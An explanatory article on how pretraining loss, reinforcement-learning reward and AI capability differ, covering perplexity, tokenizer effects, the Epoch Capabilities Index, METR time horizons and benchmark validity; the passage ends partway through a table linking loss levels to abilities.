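# How loss and reward differ from what an AI system can do

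## What loss, reward and capability each measure

OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. But their capability scores were 127 and 149, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026).

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every piece of text that could come next. Its output depends on its parameters, which are billions of adjustable numbers. Training adjusts these numbers to improve a computed quantity. At first that quantity is the loss, and lower is better. Later it is the reward, a score that an environment or a grader gives to what the model has done, and higher is better. Capability, meaning which problems the finished system can solve, has no known formula, but it is usually what people who buy, use or regulate AI systems care about, rather than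 loss or reward.

### Predicting the next token

A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts text into tokens, which are short words, fragments of longer ones, and punctuation marks. The model's parameters start out random. *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) gives the example of the phrase "the cat jumped on the". The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, the training program looks up the probability of the token that actually came next, and a learning algorithm adjusts the parameters to raise that probability next time. Nobody has to label the data because the text already contains the right answers, so developers can train the model on a good part of the internet.

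A model could achieve a low loss by memorising its training text. To check for this, developers hold some text back from training and measure the loss on it. A low loss on held-out text means that the model has learned patterns that also apply to text it wasn't trained on.

This stage is called pretraining, and it produces a base model. Post-training is everything developers do to the base model afterwards, including fine-tuning on example conversations and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program strengthens whatever earned a high score. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) stresses that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage, where models learn to write code and solve science problems, among other things. A loss charted beside a product's name is therefore the loss of the product's base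 model.

Specialists differ in how much emphasis they put on each stage. Raschka (2026) writes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that pretraining gives the model knowledge, post-training lets it access that knowledge, and the harness (the software around the model, with its tools and instructions) lets it apply the knowledge. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, puts more emphasis on pretraining. He writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the many other methods mostly make use of an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data.

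### Cross-entropy and perplexity

The loss in question is cross-entropy. For each token in the held-out text, take the probability that the model gave to the correct token, take the natural logarithm, and flip the sign. The loss is the mean of these penalties over all $T$ tokens:

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $p$ is the probability the model gave it after reading everything before it.

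Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model gave the correct ones probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The penalties are 0.693, 1.386 and 0.223, and the loss is their average, 0.768. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here about 2.15, so the model's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice between slightly more than two equally likely tokens. Either number can be calculated from the other, and researchers often call the loss log-perplexity.

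Because of the logarithm, confident mistakes raise the loss sharply. If the model had given the third token a probability of 0.01 and its other two predictions had stayed the same, the loss would be 2.23 and the perplexity 9.3.

The loss can also be read as a measure of compression. With a base-2 logarithm, the penalty for each token is in bits. Greene (2026) explains in *Compression and Intelligence* that this is the smallest number of bits an encoder needs to store the token so that anyone with the same model can recover it. Multiplying the three original probabilities gives 0.1, the probability the model assigned to the whole text, so the text takes 3.32 bits. On long texts, a standard technique called arithmetic coding gets within a couple of bits of the theoretical limit, so a good predictor is also a good compressor. Kaplan describes pretraining loss as a measure of how well a raw model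 compresses text, and Pachocki calls pretraining the training of a compressor. Both mean the same quantity that Raschka describes as a prediction score.

### The tokenizer and the test text

Loss is an average per token, so it depends on how the tokenizer splits the text. Suppose a second tokenizer splits the example text into four tokens, and a model that uses it gives the whole text the same probability as before, 0.1. The total penalty is still 2.303, but averaged over four tokens it gives a loss of 0.576 and a perplexity of 1.78. Both figures are lower than the first model's, although the two models predict the text equally well.

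The effect is large enough in real models to change their ranking. In *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*, Taylor and McCoy tested models from several developers on WikiText-2, a standard set of Wikipedia articles. The Mixtral tokenizer produced 13.8% more tokens than Llama 3's. When Taylor and McCoy adjusted both to the same token count, the perplexity of one Mixtral model rose 21.6%, from 4.10 to 4.99.

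Bits per byte is the total penalty for a text, in bits, divided by the number of bytes in the raw text, so it doesn't depend on the token count. A plain English letter takes one byte. If the example text is twelve characters long, its score is 3.32 divided by 12, or 0.28 bits per byte, whether the tokenizer split it into three tokens or four. Uncompressed text takes 8 bits per byte. The score is slightly inexact because most strings can be tokenized in more than one way, and an exact score would sum the model's probability over all of them, which takes a great deal of computing.

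Loss depends on the text being predicted, whatever unit is used. Greene used three models from the open Qwen3 family to compress several texts. The largest, with 14 billion parameters, needed 0.60 bits per byte for English news articles from 2026 and 1.87 for *Finnegans Wake*, James Joyce's novel in an idiom of his own. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, needed 0.80 for the news. Switching from the news to the novel therefore tripled the largest model's score, while using a model 23 times larger cut the score for the news by only a quarter. The gap between the texts was much smaller for gzip, an ordinary compression program, which needed 3.03 bits per byte for the news and 3.68 for the novel. How hard a text is to predict depends partly on what the predictor has already learned.

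These two effects limit what anyone can read from the loss curves that the big laboratories have published. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, note that OpenAI measured 13 of its models on one fixed held-out set from its own codebase, so differences in text don't distort comparisons between those models. However, OpenAI switched tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a blog post, passes on a concern that the curve may not correct for the switch. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, which generally means fewer tokens and a higher loss on each, so an uncorrected switch would hide some real improvement. Loss levels can't be compared between companies, because OpenAI and Anthropic each use their own data and units. Faisal (2026), in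 *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that Kaplan advises comparing only the shapes of the two curves.

### Reward and return

In reinforcement learning the model acts, and something scores the result. The setting in which it acts is the environment: a set of maths problems, say, or a computer on which it can edit files and run commands. Each score is a reward, and the return is the sum of the rewards over one attempt:

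$$G = r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_T$$

Some designers multiply later rewards by a factor slightly below one, so that early success counts for more. In many environments for language models, the only reward comes at the end, so the return is that reward.

The grader may be a program that checks an answer or runs a test suite, in which case developers call the rewards verifiable. It may also be another model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose the output they prefer from each pair, a preference model learns to predict their choices, and its prediction becomes the reward. A high reward then means that the preference model rates the output highly, which is a proxy for what those people would think of it.

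An agent that repairs a faulty program might earn 1 point if the repaired program passes all the tests and lose 0.01 for each command it runs. If it succeeds in 20 commands, its return is 0.80. The same behaviour would have a return of 1.00 if the designer dropped the penalty for commands, and −0.20 if the designer kept the penalty but added a test that the repair fails.

Reward points, unlike the bits used to measure loss, have no fixed meaning. Multiplying every reward in an environment by ten makes all the returns ten times larger without changing how good and bad behaviour rank. An average return of 0.80 on school arithmetic is barely comparable to 0.80 on research mathematics. A loss test also gives every model the same tokens in the same order, whereas in an environment a model's early actions affect the situations it meets later, so two models can earn equal returns from quite different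 experience. To interpret a return, a reader needs to know the tasks, the scoring rules and the grader that applied them.

### Capability as a conditional

Watching what a model does is not enough to find out what it can do. Harding and Sharadin (2024) show why in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, using the example of Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. He may get one vase right by luck, or get one wrong because the light is poor. Even a perfect record can mislead, since he may have seen these vases before with their labels on, or he may be sorting them by condition in a batch where the forgeries happen to be the shabby ones.

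The philosophers Harding and Sharadin think most people in machine learning use a simple rule that a model has a capability if it reliably succeeds under some conditions. The conditions are the wording of the prompt, the method of drawing an output from the model's probabilities, and the software around the model. The rule allows for failures caused by poor conditions, but it also counts successes that don't require the capability, such as repeating a memorised answer. A model told "Whatever I ask, output 57" and then asked for 23 + 34 will also give the right answer without adding anything.

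So they add a clause. A model can do a task if, in some set of conditions, its output reliably succeeds whenever the best explanation of that output is that it aims at the task. For short, they say the model would succeed if it "tried", without implying will or intention. One test they propose for trying uses only behaviour. The output should change when the input changes in a way that matters to the task, and otherwise stay the same. For example, if 23 + 34 becomes 24 + 34, a model that is adding changes its answer from 57 to 58, while a model instructed to output 57 still outputs 57. If the question is reworded as "the sum of 23 and 34", the adding model still answers 57. The evaluator discards the outputs that fail this test and counts successes among the rest.

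A base model can fail under one prompt and succeed under another. Suppose a user types "What is 23 + 34?" and the model continues with "What is 41 + 17?", because its training text often lists such questions together on worksheets. If the user puts five solved sums before the question, the model answers 57, and it keeps answering correctly when the numbers change. An evaluation that used only the bare prompt would score its arithmetic at zero. On Harding and Sharadin's analysis, the first output doesn't count because it was not an attempt at addition, and the later outputs show an ability the model already had, because its parameters were the same under both prompts.

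They interpret few-shot prompting in much the same way, as partly a means of getting the model to attempt the right task. They interpret a request for step-by-step reasoning differently, because the model is already attempting the task and the request raises the chance that it succeeds. In both cases they credit the model with the capability, because success under one good set of conditions is enough.

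A model trained with human feedback to refuse to write hate speech will often still write it when given an adversarial prompt. Harding and Sharadin conclude that such training mostly changes how often a model attempts a task, and doesn't change how likely it is to succeed when it tries.

Elicitation is the search for good conditions, using prompts, tools, computing time and a limited amount of fine-tuning. Harding and Sharadin count a fine-tuned model as a new model because its parameters have changed. They still accept fine-tuning as indirect evidence, because if a very small amount of extra training brings out a skill, the original model probably had it already. Their definition requires success only under "some set of conditions", so a reliable success under one prompt establishes the capability, provided it passes the test for trying. If evaluators fail to find such conditions within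 their budget, the model may still have the capability.

*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines a capability more strictly than Harding and Sharadin do. A model's average performance over a whole distribution of questions and prompts has to stay well above a baseline and hold up under small changes of wording. A model that can add only after one peculiar prompt would meet Harding and Sharadin's definition but not this one. *The Master Key Hypothesis* would call that capability latent, because prompting or steering can bring it out, whereas an absent capability takes training. Which definition is better depends on the purpose. Someone worried about misuse should want the more permissive one, because a determined user will look for the peculiar prompt. A firm that wants to know how a system will treat its customers is better off with the definition based on average performance.

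Harding and Sharadin admit that the permissive definition has a weakness. If training worked so well that no prompt could get the model to attempt hate speech, it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet most people would say it had lost the ability. They suggest requiring that the model have a real probability of taking some action that leads to the result. Behavioural tests are also limited, because an evaluator without access to the training data cannot easily tell how far to reword a question before it stops being one the model has memorised.

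### Hard and soft measures

Loss and reward are hard metrics in the sense that a program computes them without a person judging each case, they change gradually as the model's parameters change, and the training algorithm optimizes them directly. A single reward is often all or nothing, but the average over many attempts changes smoothly with the model's probability of taking each action. People use their judgement earlier, when they choose the training text, write the tests or pick the better of two outputs for the preference model to learn from.

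Capability has no single precise measure. A system can have many capabilities, and there is no natural rule for adding skill at translation to skill at debugging. The result of an assessment also depends on how much effort went into eliciting the capability and on what a person decides to count as success. A training algorithm needs a number to optimize, so someone has to choose one to stand in for the capability.

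Nothing in the definitions of loss and reward connects them to capability. An extremely low loss guarantees that a model can mimic a very wide range of patterns, but by itself it guarantees little else. Nobody could work out from the formula what loss corresponds to the ability to run a laboratory or find a flaw in a contract. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin therefore distinguish two claims. The first is that held-out loss falls in a regular way as developers use more computing power, a pattern known as a scaling law. An experiment could refute this claim. The second is that new abilities appear as the loss falls, but its proponents do not predict which abilities or when. Raschka also calls log-perplexity a prediction metric, not a measure of success at tasks, and finds it fascinating how well it still tracks the performance that people perceive in real use. Researchers discovered that correlation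 by measuring, and it could have turned out otherwise.

Benchmark scores lie between the hard metrics and the soft one. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a fixed scoring method, so its score is usually computed as automatically as a loss, but it is less clear what the score shows about ability. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) describes a benchmark score as a noisy aggregate over very different items, any of which a model may fail because the question was ambiguous or the scoring program misread the answer. Harding and Sharadin mention a coding test on which GPT-4 seemed to get worse between updates, although only the way it formatted its code had changed.

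Test scores overstate what a model can do just as often as they understate it. GPT-4 had memorised much of a well-known set of cause-and-effect problems. BERT, an older language model, did well on tests of logical inference largely by following crude rules, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Its performance dropped when researchers wrote examples on which those rules gave the wrong answer. Composite scales such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, and measures of task length such as the time horizon, are based on scores like these.

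Some capabilities may never have a good benchmark. Harding and Sharadin's examples include writing beautiful poetry, where judges disagree, and making scientific discoveries, where nobody can write the answer key in advance. Mathematics is a partial exception, since a proof checker can grade a new proof.

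## How capability is put on a scale

A benchmark can compare two models only if both have scores on it and it is neither too easy nor too hard for them. GPT-4, from March 2023, scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems, and 1% on a mock version of the AIME, an American competition for strong high-school mathematicians. GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 87% on the mock AIME. Testing GPT-5 on GSM8K would reveal very little, as would testing a model weaker than GPT-4 on the mock AIME. To track progress over several years, researchers have to combine tests of different difficulty on one scale. The two best-known attempts are the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and the time horizon.

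### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes the ECI. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method. It starts with a table of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Most cells are empty because nobody runs every model on every test. The paper's table had 179 models and 38 benchmarks but only 1,324 scores, so about a fifth of it was full. It excluded models with results on three or fewer benchmarks.

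They then assume that one formula produced all the scores:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

$C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, and $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$. $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that converts any number into a score between 0 and 100%. When capability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. The slope $\alpha_b$ sets how quickly scores climb as capability rises. A benchmark whose questions are similarly hard has a steep slope, because a model that can answer one can answer most of the others.

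A fitting program estimates the capabilities and difficulties from the scores. It starts with every $C_m$ and $D_b$ at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them all together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Models tested on several benchmarks let the program place models with no benchmark in common on the same scale. In the data that Epoch AI publishes for three mathematics benchmarks, LLaMA-65B has a score only for GSM8K and GPT-5 has none for it, but GPT-4 has scores for both GSM8K and the mock AIME, which links the other two models.

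The fit does not determine the scale's units or zero point. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope gives the same predictions, and so does adding 10 to every capability and difficulty. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. For the public index, Epoch AI rescaled the scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and GPT-5 has 150.

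Two published results are enough to draw a rough curve for the mock AIME by hand. GPT-4.1 has an ECI of 136.25 and scored 38%, and GPT-5, at its medium setting, has an ECI of 150 and scored 87%. Inverting the logistic curve turns the two scores into −0.49 and 1.90. The gap of 2.39, spread over 13.75 ECI points, gives a slope of 0.174 per point, and the curve crosses 50% at a difficulty of about 139.1. Gemini 2.0 Flash has an ECI of 134.61, so its predicted score is

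$$\sigma\big(0.174 \times (134.61 - 139.1)\big) \approx 0.32$$

and its real score was 31%. The same curve does badly for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, predicting 28% when the model scored 9%. Epoch AI fits its curves to all the available results, which gives a better curve than two points can, but single models still miss it by a wide margin.

Some of these misses follow a pattern. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compares the general index with versions built from one subject's benchmarks. Anthropic's Claude models have done better on software tests than their general ECI predicts in most generations, and worse on mathematics, although the gap in mathematics may be closing. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis by Greg Burnham, who found that two numbers explain most of the variation in benchmark scores. One is roughly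 the general capability in the formula. Burnham named the other "Claudiness", for strong coding but weak vision and mathematics. A highly specialised model can have a low ECI but be very good at its specialty.

The method borrows from item response theory, which examiners use to put people and exam questions on a common scale. Examiners usually know whether each person answered each question correctly, but Ho and colleagues use each model's average score on a benchmark because many developers publish nothing more detailed. If someone split a benchmark into two similar halves and entered them separately, the benchmark would count about twice as much, even though the models' answers hadn't changed.

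Adding a new benchmark to the index can slightly change the scores of older models. In November 2026, Epoch's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2.

### Anthropic's version

Anthropic reports a separate figure, the AECI, for its own models. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic (2026) describes it as an internal fork, or modified copy, of the ECI. It uses the same statistical method with different data. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on that system card, the AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of which Anthropic keeps private. Few scores connect the internal tests with the public ones, so an AECI of 150 and an ECI of 150 don't mean the same thing.

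Outsiders can't recalculate the AECI without the internal scores, and the set of evaluations behind it changes between launches. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*, by a statistician who now works on the public ECI, notes that Anthropic used 11 evaluations for Claude Opus 4.8, against 25 for previous launches. Earlier models' values on Anthropic's chart also shifted slightly. Anyone comparing two Claude models should therefore take both values from the same chart.

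Anthropic also uses the index to look for acceleration. It fits two straight lines to AECI over time, joined at a particular earlier model, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio above 1 means the index has climbed faster since that model.

### METR's time horizon

An ECI of 150 means nothing by itself. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, wanted a scale in units people already understand, and chose how long a task takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), from a METR team led by Thomas Kwa and Ben West, defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take on tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

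METR first assembles tasks of very different lengths, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. David Rein, one of its researchers, gives examples in an interview with Filan (2026), *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. Picking out the file most likely to contain a password takes seconds. Writing a 20- or 30-line script to process a small data file takes an experienced data scientist a few minutes. Repairing a neural network with scrambled internal word representations takes a machine-learning engineer about eight hours.

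METR then times people with relevant expertise as they attempt the tasks. It takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which keeps one very slow person from dominating the result. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary mean is two and a half. METR estimates the length of some tasks without timing anyone.

Finally, each model attempts the tasks, and METR fits a logistic curve to its successes and failures:

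$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

Here $t$ is the human time for the task, $h$ is the model's time horizon, and $\beta$ is the steepness of the curve. The form is the same as Epoch's, with the log of the time horizon in place of capability and the log of task length in place of difficulty. Suppose $h$ is two hours and $\beta$ is 0.6, with logarithms to base 2. A half-hour task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so the model succeeds with probability $\sigma(1.2)$, or 77%. On an eight-hour task the probability is 23%. A user who needs an 80% success rate would have to keep tasks under about 24 minutes.

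The time horizon always refers to how long a task takes a human. A model with a two-hour horizon may finish or fail a two-hour task in five minutes. The horizon also describes performance on the kind of task METR uses and doesn't automatically apply to other kinds.

Filan raises a good objection to using human time as a measure of difficulty. Multiplying two two-digit numbers by hand takes a couple of minutes, and so does solving a simple differential equation, if METR times only people who know how. Yet most people would call the equation harder. Rein answers that METR wants to leave expertise out of the measure. Models could already answer olympiad questions that very few people can, while failing at errands that almost anyone can run. Rein thinks length, meaning something like the number of actions a task requires, comes closer to capturing what the models lacked, though he calls this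 speculative.

When Filan and Rein spoke in September 2025, the longest horizons were about two hours and had doubled roughly every seven months for five or six years. Growth has since been faster. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

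In the same update, METR says that capabilities "are getting harder to measure", a problem that had already appeared with its previous set of tasks. In January, METR (2026) noted that relatively few of those tasks were still beyond the newest models. About a month later, it estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that the suite had few very long tasks and that, for most of them, METR had guessed the human times rather than measured them. If a model passes nearly every task, there are almost no failures from which to estimate where the curve should fall.

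Longer tasks with checkable answers fix only part of this problem, because much long work has no answer key. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes some open-ended tasks in METR's new suite. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR staff judged none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. Results like these can't be converted into a time horizon in hours.

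### Order and distance

Celsius is an interval scale because going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same amount of warming as going from 20 to 30. Places in a race form an ordinal scale because they show who beat whom but not by how much. Most public claims about the pace of AI rely on an interval scale. For example, "progress has doubled" makes sense only if a point gained this year is the same size as a point gained last year.

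Epoch AI says the ECI is linear in this sense, so in theory a jump from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about may not be linear in ECI. Benchmark scores are clearly not linear in ECI. On the rough curve for the mock AIME, going from 110 to 120 raises the predicted score from 0.6% to 3.5%, while going from 140 to 150 raises it from 54% to 87%.

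Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of general capability, including the ECI, has a good y-axis, one on which equal distances are equal improvements. The ECI's spacing comes from the logistic curve. On that curve, with a slope of 1, a score increase from 27% to 50% is one unit and an increase from 27% to 88% is three. Other S-shaped curves fit the scores about as well and would space the models differently, but would barely change their order.

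Lewis points out that time in hours, though it looks more solid, gives an implausible result when taken literally. METR estimated time horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. If capability is proportional to the horizon, this one version update was a bigger advance than the whole history of AI up to Opus 4.5, which few people believe. Counted in doublings, the step is a more modest 1.3, and growth that looked explosive becomes nearly a straight line. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a doubling of the time horizon corresponded to about 5 ECI points, so the ECI's steady line and the time horizon's exponential curve largely show the same progress on different scales.

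Successive doublings of an AI system's time horizon may not be equal gains in capability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the log of the time a task takes humans. Difficulty for AI hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are a factor of ten.

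Lewis's more worrying point is that benchmark designers aim for tests that separate the current models, so the scale changes along with the models it measures. Ho and colleagues found that the ECI trend steepened in April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, and METR saw its doubling time shorten in the same year. These may not be two independent confirmations of faster progress, because designers also began producing many more tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning around then, and the new reasoning models were good at all three. Lewis calculates that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones. METR's suite also combines short tasks with longer ones that probably separate models more sharply. Both trends could therefore have steepened where one kind of test gives way to the other, without any change in the underlying pace. Lewis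 regards this explanation as consistent with the data but unproven.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew wide attention for its estimate of how fast capabilities are advancing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises the estimate as about twice the rate between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. This ratio compares slopes on a capability index, so it is reliable only to the extent that equal steps on the index represent equal gains in capability.

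Even if Lewis is right, the scales may still be useful, because many uses don't need equal intervals. Saying that GPT-5 is more capable than GPT-4 requires only an order, and Lewis accepts that the order mostly holds. People can also tell large gaps from small ones without a unit of measurement. For example, they can see that the United States and North Korea differ more in how democratic they are than Iceland and the United States do.

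A forecaster who extends a line on the ECI chart and converts the result into something observable, such as an expected benchmark score, is relying on a past regularity. The forecast can work even if the points aren't equal steps of "true" capability, as long as the regularity holds, and that can be checked. Ho and colleagues fitted a line between their capability estimates and the log of METR's time horizons, using about 60% of the models METR had measured and keeping the rest for validation. The estimates accounted for 85% of the variation in log time horizon ($R^2 = 0.85$), compared with a median of 62% for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data.

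Trends in time horizon hold up fairly well when the analysis changes. When *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and for failed human attempts, the doubling time never changed by as much as 10%. The horizons themselves were less robust. Counting the failed attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a consistent error as large as the usual difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every task's length by the same amount shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope, for example if METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test for that.

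Forecasts from these scales are sometimes wrong. Ho and colleagues estimated that the best models were gaining 0.55 units a year, or about 13 points on the public ECI. Starting from GPT-5's 150 in August 2025, that rate gives about 166 for November 2026, and the top of their confidence interval gives about 170. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174. The miss is informative because the forecast and the result are in the same units, but we can't tell from the miss alone how much of the extra gain came from faster progress and how much from changes in the tests.

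Detecting a change in the pace of progress is harder than extending a trend line. When Ho and colleagues tested their detector on simulated data, it usually caught a doubling of the pace within two or three months, but it also raised false alarms in, on average, 38% of the simulations without any acceleration. They recommend treating an alarm as a reason to look for other evidence.

### Whether benchmarks measure what they name

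Even if its spacing were perfect, the ECI would still measure how well models score on benchmarks. We would still need evidence that a benchmark called "reasoning" tests reasoning. Psychologists use the term "construct validity" for how far a test score supports claims about what the test is supposed to measure.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examines how carefully designers build benchmarks. The review began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and screening by GPT-4o mini cut them to 522. Twenty-nine experts then read these, kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark, and answered 21 questions about each. The questions covered what the designers said they were measuring, which tasks they chose, how they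 scored the answers and what they claimed from the results.

Most articles (78%) defined the ability they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. "Harmlessness", for instance, has no agreed meaning. Fewer than 10% of benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, while 41% used at least some artificial ones, such as questions about what the characters in an invented conversation believe. Most (81%) scored at least part of the test by exact match with a stored answer. Only 16% gave error estimates or used statistical tests to compare models, so readers often could not tell whether one model's lead over another was due to chance. Just over half (53%) offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

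Bean and colleagues give an example of how a sensible-looking choice of test questions can mislead. A designer might test mathematics by reusing questions from the AIME. Students take that exam without calculators, so its writers choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model could do well on these questions and still make mistakes with larger numbers.

The review found GSM8K to be a generally valid test of school mathematics, with two reservations. Its creators sometimes describe it as a test of reasoning more broadly, which is a bigger claim. Models have also done markedly worse on newly written questions of the same kind, probably because the original questions had leaked into their training data. In Epoch's data, Falcon-40B and Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B both have an ECI of about 104, but Falcon-40B scored 25% on GSM8K and Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B scored 66%. The difference could come from leaked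 questions, heavy training on similar problems or real skill at arithmetic, and the scores don't show which.

The review's experts double-checked only 46 articles and agreed moderately well on those. Conference papers leave out many tests that companies and evaluation groups publish themselves, so the review's percentages don't describe every benchmark in the ECI.

Combining benchmarks helps with some of these problems. A composite of 38 tests dilutes the effect of one with a faulty answer key or another that happens to suit a particular model. It can't remove a bias that most of the tests share, such as a bias toward short, self-contained problems with a stored answer. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

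## Why lower loss usually brings more ability

Benchmark scores and time horizons require a working system and a set of tasks, but a developer can compute loss while a model is still in training, without choosing any tasks. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because laboratories can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. These forecasts work only if a model that predicts text better is also better at other things. An argument about compression gives a reason to expect this, and several sets of experiments support it.

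### The compression argument

A model gets better at predicting text, and so at compressing it, by finding regularities in the text. Early in training, it learns simple ones, such as which tokens are common, how to spell and which words usually follow "on the other". It soon exhausts these, and the remaining errors are on tokens that can't be predicted from spelling and grammar alone. The model can reduce those errors only by learning something about whatever produced the text.

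Suppose a file of code defines a function, and a few lines later a test states what the function should return for the input 7. Grammar alone lets a model predict only that some number comes next. To give the right number a high probability, the model has to somehow work out what the function does.

A text of the digits of π is a more extreme case. The ten digits appear about equally often and in no obvious pattern, so a model that relies on frequencies can't get its loss below ln 10 (about 2.303) per digit. A model that calculates π can reduce its loss to zero.

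A model can memorise answers instead of learning the rule, but only to a limited extent. According to *The Slogan Strikes Again*, a blog post about the slogan "compression is intelligence", a large enough model could reach a perfect loss on its training text by storing all of it, but actual models are too small and have to learn something more compact. For example, there are 810 billion addition problems with two six-digit numbers, and a training text contains few of them. The method of adding column by column and carrying takes very little room and solves them all.

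Information theory makes the argument more exact. Let $s$ be the probabilities with which the source of a text (its writers, say) actually produces each next token, and $p$ the model's probabilities. On a long enough text,

$$\text{loss} = H(s) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(s\,\|\,p)$$

$H(s)$ is the entropy of the source, the average penalty that a perfect predictor would still incur. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra penalty for using the wrong probabilities. It is never negative, and it is zero only when $p$ matches $s$ exactly. For example, if someone ends 80% of their emails with "Regards" and 20% with "Thanks", the entropy of that choice is 0.500. A model that gives each word 50% has a loss of 0.693, of which 0.193 is divergence. Learning this person's habits removes the 0.193 but cannot reduce the loss below 0.500.

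So a model with a very low divergence must reproduce the behaviour of whatever wrote the text, including any calculation or reasoning that shows in the words. This doesn't establish which abilities a model acquires as the divergence falls. A model can lower its average penalty by learning to multiply or by learning more football results, and the loss doesn't show which it did. *The Slogan Strikes Again* itself warns against taking the slogan too literally.

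An important skill can also have little effect on the average loss if few tokens depend on it. If 1% of the tokens in a text depend on careful reasoning, and a model learns to cut its penalty on those tokens from 3.0 to 0.5, its loss falls by only 0.025. For comparison, Cotra and Denain found that the loss of OpenAI's base models fell by about 0.022 a year between 2022 and early 2026.

### Pachocki's ladder

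Pachocki connects particular levels of loss with particular abilities. Yang (2026) lists these levels in *OpenAI Publishes Internal "Perplexity" Data on Its Large Models*, an article on the Chinese technology site DoNews. Each is a base model's loss on OpenAI's held-out code. The middle column below converts each loss into the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the correct tokens.

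| Loss | Typical probability of the correct token | Abilities that Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation; this was the base of the first ChatGPT |
| about 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Effective step-by-step reasoning, which led to OpenAI's o-series of reasoning models |
| below 0.80 | above 45% | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and advanced mathematics |
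| about 0.76 | 47% | Solving one long-standing open mathematical problem after another |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | New abilities that nobody has identified yet |

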